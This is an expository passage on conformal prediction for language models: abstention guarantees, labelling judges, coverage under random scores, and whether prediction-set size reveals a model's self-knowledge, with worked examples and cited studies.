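With 999 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the system may answer at most 99 of them wrongly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Yadkori et al., 2024) gives a guarantee of this kind, using a score based on how similar a model's sampled answers are to one another.

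A system that never answers is never wrong, so it satisfies this promise at every error level. Declining questions at random also reduces the share of all questions answered wrongly. When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o decline questions, in an experiment that involved no conformal guarantee, wrong answers fell from 36% of all questions to about 13%. Declining the same number at random would have reduced them to about 15%, so nearly all of the improvement came from answering less often.

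A stronger promise limits the share of errors among the answers that users receive:

P(the answer is wrong | the system answers) ≤ α.

The two probabilities differ by a factor of P(the system answers). If a system answers a fifth of all questions and meets the weaker guarantee at α = 0.1, up to half of its answers could be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to claim filtering, where texts that say only "I don't know enough to respond" count towards the 80% or 90% of texts without false claims.

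A developer can obtain the stronger promise with the binomial test that Quach and colleagues use, as long as the questions are independent draws. She fixes a threshold using other data, runs the system on fresh labelled questions, and counts errors only among the questions it answers. Suppose it answers 100 and gets four wrong. If the true error rate among answers were 10%, the probability of four or fewer errors would be about 2.4%, so she can accept the threshold at δ = 0.05. She could not accept it with five errors, because the probability of five or fewer is 5.8%. A system that never answers fails the test because its p-value is 1, and a system that makes no errors needs at least 29 answers to pass.

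The stronger guarantee is not always achievable. If a score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the error rate among the answers given equals the model's overall error rate at every threshold. A system that meets the stronger guarantee at a level well below the model's overall error rate therefore has information about which answers are right. That information might come from the model or from a separate scorer.

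### Who decides what is correct

All of these guarantees depend on labels, so "correct" means whatever the labeller accepted. Mohri and Hashimoto state that their guarantee holds for any definition of entailment, whether the judge is an expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact checker. They counted claims labelled "factual" or "subjective" as acceptable, and those labelled "unverifiable" or "false" as errors. Counting subjective claims as errors would produce a different threshold from the same texts and change what the guarantee means.

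Automatic judges make large experiments practical. Emmenegger and colleagues used GPT-5.4, with the help of each person's Wikipedia article, to judge 20 draft biographies for each of 682 people, more than 13,000 in all. Li and colleagues accept an answer if a small language model rates it as similar enough to the reference answer. When they changed the required similarity, the minimum risk level also changed, so the lowest error a model can reach depends partly on the judge.

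A valid guarantee can also mislead if the judge makes mistakes. For the X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues used CheXbert, a program that labels reports for 14 conditions. A generated report passed if all its labels matched those of a radiologist's report. In one case, sampling stopped after three reports, and only the third passed. It mentioned scarring at the top of the right lung, but the scarring was in the left. CheXbert's labels do not distinguish the two lungs, so the set counted as a success.

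Calibrating with a strict judge is safer. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee also holds for the true standard if the judge used in calibration never accepts an answer that the true standard would reject. For trivia, they required an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. This rule rejects some correct answers that are worded differently, so real coverage should be at least as high as measured coverage, though the sets may be larger than necessary.

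If a judge is sometimes too lenient, the guarantee weakens by at most the share of outputs it wrongly accepts. For example, if the judge accepts at least 90% of outputs, and wrongly accepts 5% of all outputs, then at least 85% are correct. Estimating that 5% takes a better judge, usually a person. The wrongly accepted share may be hardest to keep low when one language model judges another, because the two may share misconceptions. A false claim that both models treat as true would count as true in the calibration data, so calibration would not set the threshold to exclude it, and the measured error rate would not include it.

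## Why the guarantee survives uninformative scores

If a developer replaced a model's scores with random numbers, the answer sets would keep their coverage guarantee but become nearly useless. Angelopoulos and Bates use this case to explain how the sets can be valid even when the model's uncertainty estimates are arbitrarily bad. Random scores make each set a random sample of the possible answers, and calibration makes the sample large enough to contain the right answer at the promised rate.

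The proof from ranks assumed a fixed rule for turning a question and an answer into a score, but a random number doesn't come from such a rule. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) deals with this by treating the random number as part of each example. If the numbers for the calibration questions and the new question are drawn independently from one source, as the questions are, then so are the scores, and the new score is still equally likely to take any rank.

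### One test, three orderings

In a hypothetical test with four options per question, a model ranks the options from most to least probable. The right option comes first in 80% of questions, second in 15% and third in 5%. The error level is 0.1, and the calibration set is large enough that we can ignore sampling error.

The option in position r gets the score r − 1 + u, where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The top option scores between 0 and 1, the next between 1 and 2, and so on. The random part lets the threshold fall partway through a position, so coverage can be exactly 90%.

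The threshold is the score that 90% of right options fall below. With the model's own order, 80% of right options score below 1, and another 15% are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Reaching 90% takes two-thirds of that 15%, so the threshold is 1.67. The set always includes the top option, includes the next one two-thirds of the time, and never includes the other two, so it has 1.67 options on average.

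If the options are shuffled at random, the right one is equally likely to be in any position, so the top three positions cover only 75% of questions. To reach 90% coverage, the set must also include the last option 60% of the time, which brings the average set size to 3.60 options.

Finally, we can reverse the model's order, so that its top-ranked option comes last. The first three positions now contain the right option in 20% of questions, so the last position has to supply the other 70% needed for 90% coverage. Since the right option is last in 80% of questions, the prediction set must include the last option in 70/80 of questions, or 87.5%.

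| Order of the options | Coverage | Average options in the set | Chance that the right option ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 90% | 1.67 | 92% |
| Random | 90% | 3.60 | 50% |
| Reversed | 90% | 3.88 | 8% |

The last column measures how well a score discriminates among the options. It ranges from very good to very bad, while coverage stays the same. Even a perfect score, which would put the right option first every time, would give 90% coverage here. The threshold would be 0.90, so the set would contain only the right option for nine questions out of ten and be empty for the tenth.

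With random scores, the average set size doesn't depend on the model or the subject of the test. Random scores don't distinguish the right option from the wrong ones, so if the right option passes 90% of the time, every other option does too. The average set therefore contains 90% of the options, which is 3.6 out of four or 90 out of a hundred.

The reversed order does worse than chance, but it contains as much information as the model's own order, since reversing it again recovers that order. Split conformal prediction can't make this correction, because calibration changes the threshold but not the order of the options. In one question out of eight, the reversed set leaves out the option most likely to be right and keeps the other three.

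A constant score is the same for every option of every question, so it contains no information. Because all the scores tie, every option passes. A developer who wanted exactly 90% coverage could return all four options nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise. These sets would average 3.6 options, the same as sets built from random scores. The guarantee would hold even for an exam in a language that neither she nor the model can read.

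### Random scores in claim filtering

In claim filtering, the price of an uninformative score is that most of the text disappears. Suppose every answer has ten claims, two of them false, and the scorer gives each claim a random number, as in one of Mohri and Hashimoto's baselines. Let p be the probability that a claim survives. The filtered text has no false claims when both false ones are deleted, so a 90% target requires

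(1 − p)² = 0.9, or p ≈ 0.051.

Each claim, true or false, has the same chance p of surviving the filter, about 5%. The chance that all ten are deleted is (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9⁵, or 59%. On average, the filter keeps 0.4 of the eight true claims. With perfect scores, it would delete the two false claims and keep all eight true ones, and every text would be correct.

More generally, if f of m claims are false and the scores are random, a fraction (1 − α)^(m/f) of outputs will be empty. With one false claim in ten instead of two, that would be 35%. According to *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), the quality of a filtered text depends on how well the scorer assesses individual claims and on how common false claims are. With random scores, quality depends only on how common false claims are.

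The 90% success rate in this example consists of 59% of texts that are empty and 31% that say something and are correct. The other 10% contain a false claim, which amounts to 24% of the texts that say anything. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that counting empty texts as factual can inflate the usual success rate. They propose reporting two other figures: the share of outputs that are not empty (41% in this example) and the share of those that are free of false claims (76%).

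A stricter threshold cannot bring the random scorer below 20% on the second measure, the error rate among non-empty texts. As p shrinks, the non-empty texts tend to consist of a single claim, and a claim picked at random is false 20% of the time. Random scores therefore cannot guarantee a rate under 10%, nor can they meet the stronger of the two guarantees about abstention. This section's argument covers only guarantees that an uninformative output can satisfy.

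Chen and colleagues observed the same trade-off with real scorers. They replaced a quarter of the true claims in a set of biographies with plausible errors. A language model wrote these errors by altering the true claims, and the researchers kept only those the model judged it might have made itself. When they planted errors at the same rate in the calibration biographies, the filtered texts met the target, but many more of them were empty than when neither set had planted errors. They conclude that the scorers could not tell the planted errors from true claims. Calibration made up for this by raising the threshold, which deleted true claims along with the errors.

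### What valid coverage is evidence for

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let K be the hypothesis that a model has self-knowledge and its scores make use of it, and let C be the observation that the system meets its coverage target. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of K after seeing C = odds of K before × P(C | K) / P(C | not K).

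The proof from ranks applies to any score, so the two probabilities on the right are equal and the ratio is 1. Someone who gave the model a 30% chance of having self-knowledge should still give it 30% after learning that the system met its target.

The exact coverage figure can't show whether the scores are informative, because its distribution is also the same for every scorer whose scores don't tie. Coverage of 91.3% on a test set is as likely with random scores as with scores from an excellent model.

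In an experiment, Emmenegger and colleagues replaced both the model that wrote solutions to mathematics problems and the model that scored them with smaller, less capable versions from the same families. The system still met its coverage targets, so a reader could not have told from the coverage figures alone which pair of models produced them. The solutions did become somewhat less useful, mainly at strict targets.

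If the theorem's conditions hold, coverage falls below the target only through bad luck in the draw of questions. This is as likely with informative scores as with uninformative ones, so a shortfall is not evidence of the model's ignorance. A shortfall too large to be luck suggests that a condition has failed. For instance, the developer may have tuned the score on the calibration answers, or the new questions may differ from the calibration questions.

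A model can also have self-knowledge without coverage. The imaginary model described earlier attached 99% confidence to its 70 right answers and 98% to its 30 wrong ones, so its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. But if we built answer sets without calibration, adding options until their probabilities reached 90%, each set would contain one option and coverage would be 70%, 20 points below the target.

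### Valid sets without calibration data

If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its uncalibrated sets would reach their target without any graded questions. Emmenegger and colleagues work out a version of this for texts made up of several claims. They assume that each claim's score is exactly the probability that it is true, given the scores so far and that all earlier claims are true. They also assume that later scores add no information about earlier claims.

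Under these assumptions, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole text is correct. A text whose three claims score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 has a 91% chance of containing no errors. If the system returns only texts whose product is at least 1 − α, each has at least that chance of being correct, so at least 90% of the returned texts are correct when α = 0.1. The threshold is then 0.9, and setting it requires no labels. This guarantee is also the stronger kind, because it covers only the texts that users receive.

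Emmenegger and colleagues find the second assumption plausible but call the first unrealistic, and they use both only to motivate their choice of score. Even if a model did satisfy them, nobody could tell from its output. Two models can both give an option 95% when one is right 95% of the time and the other 60%. A developer must grade some answers to find out which model she has, and she can then use those graded answers to calibrate.

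If a model's probabilities were exact, calibration would change very little. In Angelopoulos and Bates's description of adaptive prediction sets, an option's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the more probable options. If the probabilities are exact and only a random fraction of the option's own probability is counted, the right option's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 0.9, which the developer would have used without calibration. An overconfident model tends to put too little probability on the right answer when its top-ranked answer is wrong, so its threshold usually comes out higher.

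A model that gives 25% to each of four shuffled options gets a threshold of 0.9, so that threshold doesn't show that a model has self-knowledge. This model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since options with 25% are right 25% of the time. Its uncalibrated sets are also valid, because three options add up to only 75% and every set therefore contains all four. Yet the model has no information about any answer. Calibrated confidence was enough to make its sets valid, and a model can have that without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

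### What the threshold records

Calibration extracts from the labelled examples what Angelopoulos and Bates call an "honest appraisal" of the model's performance. In split conformal prediction, this appraisal is a single number.

In the four-option example, the threshold for the model's own order is 1.67. It measures how far down the model's ranking we must go to include 90% of the right options, but not which questions the model gets right. Suppose a second model also ranked the right option first in 80% of questions, second in 15% and third in 5%, but failed on completely different questions. Calibration would give both models the same threshold.

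The threshold is specific to one scorer and one population of questions, and it is of little use elsewhere. The model's threshold of 1.67 would give 42% coverage if the options were randomly ordered. The random scorer's threshold of 3.60 would give 100% coverage on the model's own order, but the sets would be more than twice as large as they need to be.

Coverage depends on the labels as much as on the scores. Suppose a careless marker accepts the same model's first choice on every question. The threshold drops to 0.90, and the system returns the model's first choice nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Coverage is then 90% by the marker's labels but 72% by the correct answers, because the first choice is right only 80% of the time. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves more generally that for any pattern of errors in the calibration labels, there is some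 score function for which those errors reduce coverage.

The developer stores the threshold in the program that surrounds the model, so deleting the threshold would remove the guarantee without changing the model. Calibration doesn't change the model's weights, and the model receives no information about the result, so it gives the same distribution of replies as before when asked how confident it is.

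### Whether the system as a whole knows

A critic could accept all this and reply that it doesn't matter where the threshold is stored, because people also learn about their own reliability from graded work. Suppose a doctor reviews her old cases and finds that her first diagnosis was right 80% of the time, and that one of her first two was right 95% of the time. From then on, she investigates both when a mistake would be dangerous. Most of us would say she has learned something about herself, even though she learned it from other people's test results and keeps the figures in a notebook. By the same standard, the critic would assess the model together with its threshold. The guarantee for that system holds on new questions, so the system must contain some information that makes it hold.

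The literature on conformal prediction gives the critic some support. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the method's role is to accurately quantify the uncertainty of using a model on the current data. Mohri and Hashimoto based their design on the observation that a language model "often confidently knows" that parts of its answer are correct.

The critic is right that the system contains information that its model lacks. A developer could even give the model that information by writing in its prompt that its first choice is right 80% of the time. The information would still only be about overall rates. The doctor can use the two rates in her notebook to decide how many diagnoses to investigate, but not to identify which patients she has misjudged.

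A colleague who orders the possible diagnoses by drawing lots could make lists as reliable as the doctor's if she had a notebook too. From her old cases, she would learn that her lists must include nearly every diagnosis to contain the right one 95% of the time. Reliable lists therefore don't show that the doctor knows when she is right, because the colleague can produce them with no idea when she is right. At most, this reliability shows that each of them knows her overall error rate. This could be called self-knowledge in a loose sense, but it is not information about which answers are right, and a random number generator with a calibrated threshold has it too.

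Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee holds even for random scores, so it doesn't depend on their remark about what the model knows, though that remark may well be true.

The critic's best option is to change the premise to say that the doctor's list has only two diagnoses and includes the right one 95% of the time. Her colleague could not match that by drawing lots. This argument is better because it rests on the length of the list as well as its reliability.

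## What the size of the sets shows

In the four-option example, sets built without any information about the answers averaged 3.6 options at 90% coverage. If a system's sets on a four-option test average two options at the same coverage, something in the system carries information about which options are right.

Many researchers go further and read set size as a measure of the model's uncertainty. *Position* (2026), a paper on uncertainty measures for language models, argues that set size can reveal confident errors that agreement between samples misses. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in all 50 samples. Its agreement is 100%, the same as if it were right every time. But if such errors are common in the calibration data, they raise the threshold, which makes the sets larger at equal coverage.

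### Set size and accuracy

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a language model, LLaMA-13B, in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. They used 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. For each question, they averaged the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D over ten prompts, each with a different example question. They then randomly split each subject's questions in half 100 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

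Average coverage met the target in every subject, but set size varied a good deal. The last row of the table gives the size that random scores would produce.

| Subject | Average options at 90% target | At 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Random scores | 3.6 | 3.2 |

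LLaMA-13B's probabilities ruled out many wrong options in marketing but were almost no use in formal logic and college chemistry. The comparison is approximate because coverage ran above the target in some subjects, reaching 94% in computer security. Calibration error didn't follow the same pattern. Marketing had the smallest sets but the highest calibration error, at 7%, while high school biology had the lowest error, at 1%.

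Kumar and colleagues also grouped the questions by set size. In every subject, the model's first choice was right less often when the set was larger. In most subjects, when the set held only the model's first choice, that choice was right about 90% of the time, well above the model's overall accuracy. A user could accept those answers and send the other questions to a person.

This pattern is better evidence of self-knowledge than a small average, because ordinary competence can make the average small. In the earlier four-option example, the model's own order gave sets averaging 1.67 options, although the score had no information about which questions the model would get wrong. If the model could also flag the 20% of questions on which its first choice is wrong, the sets would need a second option on two-thirds of those questions instead of two-thirds of all questions, and the average would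 fall to 1.13. But a more accurate model without this ability could also reach 1.13. To tell the two models apart, we have to check whether the sets are larger on the questions the model gets wrong. Even if they are, an outsider might have recognized the same questions as hard.

Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another. A threshold from high school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics. Coverage was closer to the target when the subjects had similar content and accuracy, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. When each subject had its own threshold, the sets were larger for business ethics (3.4 options) than for computer science (3.2), so the computer science threshold probably made the business ethics sets too small, which someone looking only at size would have mistaken for greater certainty.

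### Ranking models by set size

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used set size to compare nine families of open models on five tasks: general knowledge, reading comprehension, commonsense inference, choosing a reply in a dialogue and choosing a summary of a document. Each task had 10,000 questions with six options, always including "I don't know" and "None of the above". The paper averaged the results over three prompts and two scores. The first score was one minus the option's probability, and the second was the adaptive score described earlier, which adds the probabilities of all the more probable options to the option's own.

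Averaged over the tasks, the models' ranking by set size was close to their ranking by accuracy. Among the models of 6 to 14 billion parameters, Qwen-14B had the highest accuracy (74%) and the smallest sets (2.17 options), while Falcon-7B had the lowest accuracy (25%) and the largest sets (3.75). The rankings differed on single tasks. In the dialogue task, InternLM-7B answered 44% of questions correctly and MPT-7B 24%, but their sets were almost the same size (3.63 and 3.59). Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions, enlarged the sets of Llama-2 models at every scale. Ye and colleagues concluded that a more accurate model may be less certain, and that benchmarks should report uncertainty as well as accuracy.

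Some of these differences in set size come from the method of measurement. On commonsense inference, Qwen-14B answered 91% of questions correctly and Yi-6B answered 76.5%, yet Qwen's sets were larger (2.02 options against 1.88). Qwen's sets also had higher coverage (95.3% against 92.4%), so the sizes aren't directly comparable. Returning only Qwen's first choice would have given about 91% coverage with one option per question, which was enough to meet the target, so the extra options came from the scores.

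The two added options also affected the sizes. Neither was ever the right answer, so a model that ignored them and guessed among the other four would get sets of about 3.6 options, close to what MPT-7B and Falcon-7B got. InternLM-7B's sets in the summary task averaged 4.47, so some of them included an added option. A model that gives probability to "I don't know" on a hard question can get a larger set than one that guesses.

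Within a single model, though, larger sets again went with lower accuracy. On general knowledge questions, with one minus the probability as the score, InternLM-7B's first choice was right 80% of the time when the set had one option, 60% when it had two, 41% when it had three and 13% when it had all six.

The models in both studies are now old, but later work has repeated the approach. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models that take both images and text, on six datasets. More accurate models had smaller sets, and the researchers conclude that "models that know more also know better what they don't know." But accuracy alone could explain this result, because a more accurate model tends to have smaller sets even if it cannot tell which questions it gets wrong.

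*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and adds them to the model's prompt. It compared eight retrieval methods on eight datasets, after turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. Methods that improved accuracy often also made the sets smaller, but this relationship did not hold when the retrieved documents were irrelevant or noisy.

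### Set size and information

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, worked out when a reduction in set size measures the value of added information, such as a retrieved document. They start with a loss that charges one point for every option in a set Γ and 1/λ points if the set misses the right answer Y:

ℓ_λ(Y, Γ) = |Γ| + (1/λ) × 1(Y ∉ Γ).

Here |Γ| is the number of options in the set, and the final term is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The parameter λ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives misses more weight.

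Adding an option y to the set costs one point. It also reduces the expected penalty by p(y | x)/λ, where p(y | x) is the true probability that y is the right answer to question x. The addition is worthwhile when that reduction is at least one point, so the best set is

{y : p(y | x) ≥ λ}.

Split conformal prediction produces a set of this form when the score is one minus the probability, except that it uses the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. In the earlier worked example, the rule was to keep any option with a probability of at least 17%, and the four options had 52%, 29%, 12% and 7%. If those were the true probabilities, the set {A, B} would have an expected loss of 2 + 0.19/0.17 = 3.12 at λ = 0.17, compared with 3.82 for option A alone and 3.41 for {A, B, C}.

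Zhang and Bates measure uncertainty by the lowest achievable expected loss. The value of added information, I_λ, is the amount by which it lowers that loss. An option of probability p adds 1 to the expected loss if it is in the set and p/λ if it is not, so with the best set it adds the smaller of the two. Averaged over all λ from 0 to 1, this smaller amount is p − p ln p, and the sum over all options is one plus Shannon's entropy. Averaging I_λ over λ therefore gives Shannon's mutual information, the amount by which added information reduces entropy.

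Their main result concerns Δ, the reduction in average set size when a model receives added information and the developer recalibrates at the same error level:

I₂ − D₂ + ε/λ₂ ≤ Δ ≤ I₁ + D₁ + ε/λ₁.

Subscript 1 marks the threshold calibrated without the added information, and subscript 2 marks the threshold calibrated with it. I₁ and I₂ are the value of that information at each threshold. The calibration term ε is the change in the actual failure rate, which tends towards zero as the calibration data grow. D₁ and D₂ are the model errors, the extra loss from choosing options by the model's probabilities when these differ from the true ones.

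If the model's probabilities are exact, both D terms are zero. With plenty of calibration data, the reduction in set size then lies between two measures of the information's value. But we can't assume that a language model's probabilities are accurate, and when they aren't, the D terms can be so large that the change in set size no longer indicates the information's value. For example, if a retrieved document contains the answer and the model ignores it, the sets stay the same size even though the information was valuable. The inequality still holds because D₂ is large.

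Kumar and colleagues told LLaMA-13B that it was the world's best expert in the subject. That prompt gives no information about which option is right, but it could shrink the sets by making the model's probabilities more accurate. The upper bound allows for this through D₁. A change in set size can therefore come from new information or from a change in how well the model uses the information it already had.

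Zhang and Bates tested their theory on 11 synthetic, tabular and image datasets, none of which involved a language model. They knew the true probabilities for the synthetic data. For the real data, they couldn't measure the model error and set it to zero, so they describe those results as corroboration rather than strict validation. The theorem compares the same task with and without a piece of information, so it doesn't establish that a model with smaller sets has more information than a different model with larger ones.

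Correia and colleagues earlier derived an upper bound on entropy that rises with set size. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to choose which question to ask next. Because it is only an upper bound, sufficiently small sets at valid coverage show that little uncertainty remains, but large sets don't show that uncertainty is high.

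### Three causes of a large set

A set that contains all four options of a question can have at least three causes.

- **The question is ambiguous.** Someone asks which state has a city called Springfield, and the options are Illinois, Massachusetts, Missouri and Oregon. All four do, so even an expert couldn't tell which one the marker had in mind.
- **The model lacks the answer.** The question is about the mayor of a small village in 1911. A local archivist would need only one option, but the model has no information that favours any of the four.
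- **The score doesn't use what the model has.** The model's token probabilities clearly favour the right option, but the developer uses its stated confidence, which is 95% for every option, so every option passes.

The set has four options in each case. *TECP* (2025) treats average set size as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. That reading is safe only after ruling out ambiguous questions and a poor scoring function as causes of large sets.

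Even a good score may not separate ambiguity from ignorance. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single probability distribution can represent randomness in the answer but not the model's lack of knowledge. A model might give each of four options 25% because all are equally defensible, or because it has never come across the subject. The paper proposes using a range of distributions, for example from several models trained on the same task. If option A has a probability between 60% and 70%, B between 30% and 40%, and C between 0 and 10%, then the set {A, B} has at least 90% coverage whichever distribution in that range is correct. A wide range indicates ignorance and a narrow range around even probabilities indicates ambiguity, but the size of the final set still combines the two.

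A developer can investigate the causes by changing one thing at a time, such as rewording the question, supplying a relevant document, or changing the score. Changing the score alone can have a large effect. In the tests by Azad and colleagues, the model InternVL3 8B answered 90% of the school science questions correctly. Its sets averaged 1.0 option when the score was one minus the probability, and 2.8 with the adaptive score. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme case with sets of candidate next tokens. The standard adaptive score gave sets of 847 tokens on average. Restricting the vocabulary and adjusting the temperature reduced this to 4.3 tokens, at 89.7% coverage.

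### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a clean test of how much the score matters, because it leaves the model's ranking of the options unchanged. It divides the model's raw outputs by a number T before they are converted into probabilities. Raising T makes the probabilities more even. Developers usually choose T to improve calibration, so they set it above 1 for an overconfident model.

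Dabah and Tirer measured the effect on image classifiers in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024). For one that sorts pictures into 100 categories, a temperature of about 1.5 gave the best calibration.

| | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Average set size, one minus the probability | 1.62 | 1.57 |
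| Average set size, adaptive score | 5.31 | 9.14 |

With the adaptive score, better calibration made the sets 72% larger. Evening out the probabilities moves some of the total to the many unlikely categories. The adaptive scores fall, and the threshold falls with them, but usually not far enough to keep the unlikely categories out. Reading size as uncertainty would suggest that the classifier had become much less certain, although it ranked the categories exactly as before. The larger sets had the benefit of spreading coverage more evenly among the categories.

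Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same effect with six calibration methods. They then chose the temperature to make the sets small, which usually meant a T below 1. For a text classifier built on the language model GPT-Neo-1.3B, choosing the temperature this way reduced the average adaptive set by almost a third, from 3.17 categories to 2.18.

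This complicates the finding of Ye and colleagues that instruction tuning makes models less certain. Half of their average set size came from the adaptive score, and instruction tuning can change how extreme a model's probabilities are. Some of the increase in set size could therefore come from that change, without any loss of information about the answers.

### Returning empty sets at random

A trick can also reduce the average size of the sets while making the output worse. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two doctors who estimate recovery times. Past cases show that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "up to four years" and is right 60% of the time. Bob tells a random three-quarters of his patients "up to five years" and tells the rest that they will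 recover immediately. He is also right 60% of the time (0.75 × 80%), but his intervals average 3.75 years to Alice's four, so he does better on the usual two measures, coverage and length, taken together.

In general, the trick returns an empty set with probability 1 − p and otherwise builds a set with the higher coverage (1 − α)/p, so overall coverage is still 1 − α. The average size falls whenever the non-empty sets grow by a smaller proportion than their coverage does. Bob's coverage for the patients who get a real estimate is a third higher than Alice's, but his intervals for them are only a quarter longer.

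The trick tends to help most when the scores are poor. In the four-option example, it would enlarge the sets built from the model's own order. For the reversed order, it could reduce the average set size from 3.88 options to 3.60, the average for random scores. Min and colleagues prove that the trick works under conditions that often hold when a model fits the data badly. It can't take the average below 3.60 without information about the answers, so sets that average well below that size are still good evidence of such information. But the trick makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. In one of Min and colleagues' simulations with a 90% target, it shortened intervals by about 1%.

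A developer could benefit from the same effect without intending to. Some methods train an additional model to estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and the results vary between training runs. A developer who reports only the run with the shortest intervals can show an improvement without using any new information. Min and colleagues propose running a method several times on the same input and measuring how much its output changes. Bob would fail this test because the same patient could get two very different answers.

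### Size at a single error level

A set's size depends on the error level, and two questions that look equally uncertain at one level can differ greatly at another. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, recommend looking at the p-values of all the options. As described earlier, the set contains every option whose p-value is above α. Here are two invented questions:

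| p-values of the four options | Options at α = 0.05 | At α = 0.1 | At α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.12, 0.03, 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.09, 0.08 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

At α = 0.1, both sets have two options, but the second-highest p-value is much larger in the second question. One way to summarize the whole list is to add up every p-value except the largest, which gives 0.17 for the first question and 0.77 for the second. This sum is the number of options beyond the first, averaged over all error levels. In experiments by Chau and colleagues, summaries of this kind were often better than set size at a single error level for deciding which predictions to withhold. The summaries still combine ambiguity, the model's ignorance and the effects of limited calibration data, and the researchers don't try to separate them.

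Comparisons between models also depend on the error level, α. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) found that the gaps between language models' set sizes changed with α. The largest gap, a factor of 2.3, appeared at α = 0.6, a 60% error rate that few users would accept.

At the usual error level of 0.1, set size stops being informative once a model is right more than 90% of the time. Dabah and Tirer tested two image classifiers with accuracies of 94.6% and 95.3%. With one minus the probability as the score, both had an average set size of 0.91, because most sets held one option and some were empty. Set sizes would be just as hard to compare between language models that get about 95% of a test right. A stricter level such as 0.01 would make the sizes differ again, but it needs at least 99 calibration questions to exclude any option.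 The threshold would then depend on the hardest 1% of the calibration questions, and many of those may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

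## Whether the useful information comes from the model itself

When sets are small at the promised coverage, something in the system separates right answers from wrong ones, but it may not be the model that wrote the answers. For example, Emmenegger and colleagues used GPT-4o scores on biographies written by Llama-3.3-70B, and those scores could have been excellent even if Llama had no information about its own errors. Using the same model to write and score the answers doesn't by itself establish self-knowledge either, because the model might judge its own claims no better than it would judge anyone else's.

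### Scorers that can read the evidence

Chen and colleagues compared a wide range of scorers for claim filtering on 601 biographies from FActScore, 1,050 problems from MATH and 1,000 search queries from Natural Questions. Each came with a reference text: the person's Wikipedia page, a note on the mathematics required, or a passage containing the answer. GPT-5 nano wrote the mathematical notes, split the answers into claims and labelled each claim true or false. On 200 claims from the biographies, its labels agreed with those of two graduate students 76.5% and 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time.

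Some scorers were open language models, with 135 million to 117 billion parameters, prompted to rate each claim. The others were entailment models, small classifiers that judge whether one text supports another. One entailment scorer compared each claim with the whole reference text. Two others compared it with each sentence of the text and combined the results.

Besides their two measures of empty output, Chen and colleagues reported the share of true claims that survived the filter. They also reported sufficient correctness, the share of outputs with enough correct information to answer the question. To separate the filter's losses from gaps in the original answers, they also computed this share for just the answers that were sufficient before filtering.

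On the biographies, the entailment model that read the whole reference text matched or beat the language models' confidence. Chen and colleagues report that it used more than 100 times less computation, but their own estimates for processing 2,000 tokens imply a smaller difference. By those estimates, the entailment model needs about 1/29 of the computation of gpt-oss-20b and 1/67 of that of Qwen3-8B. The difference would be larger if a language model were asked for each score five times, as in several of the experiments. On the mathematics problems, language-model confidence kept more true claims and left fewer outputs empty, perhaps because a note on the required mathematics seldom states the particular steps of a solution. At strict targets, filtering deleted most of the true claims in the biographies, whichever scorer was used.

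Larger language models were not reliably better scorers. Performance rose with size among the Llama models, showed no pattern among the SmolLM2 models and fell among the Qwen3 models. At a 95% target, Qwen3-0.6B preserved sufficient answers about as well as Qwen3-32B, which has more than fifty times as many parameters. The form of the question mattered more consistently than size. Asking for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging five replies helped. Asking the model to reason first or to quote its evidence did not reliably help.

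These results reveal little about unaided self-knowledge, because the scorers usually had access to the reference text. For the biographies, a claim counted as true only if the reference text supported it, and entailment models estimate that kind of support. If a person's Wikipedia page left out a true fact, a scorer that rated the fact as true would have been penalized. When Chen and colleagues withheld the references from Qwen3-4B, fewer true claims survived the filter, so part of its ability to tell true claims from false ones had come from the references. The rest came from Qwen3-4B's general competence, because it was scoring answers written by GPT-5 nano.

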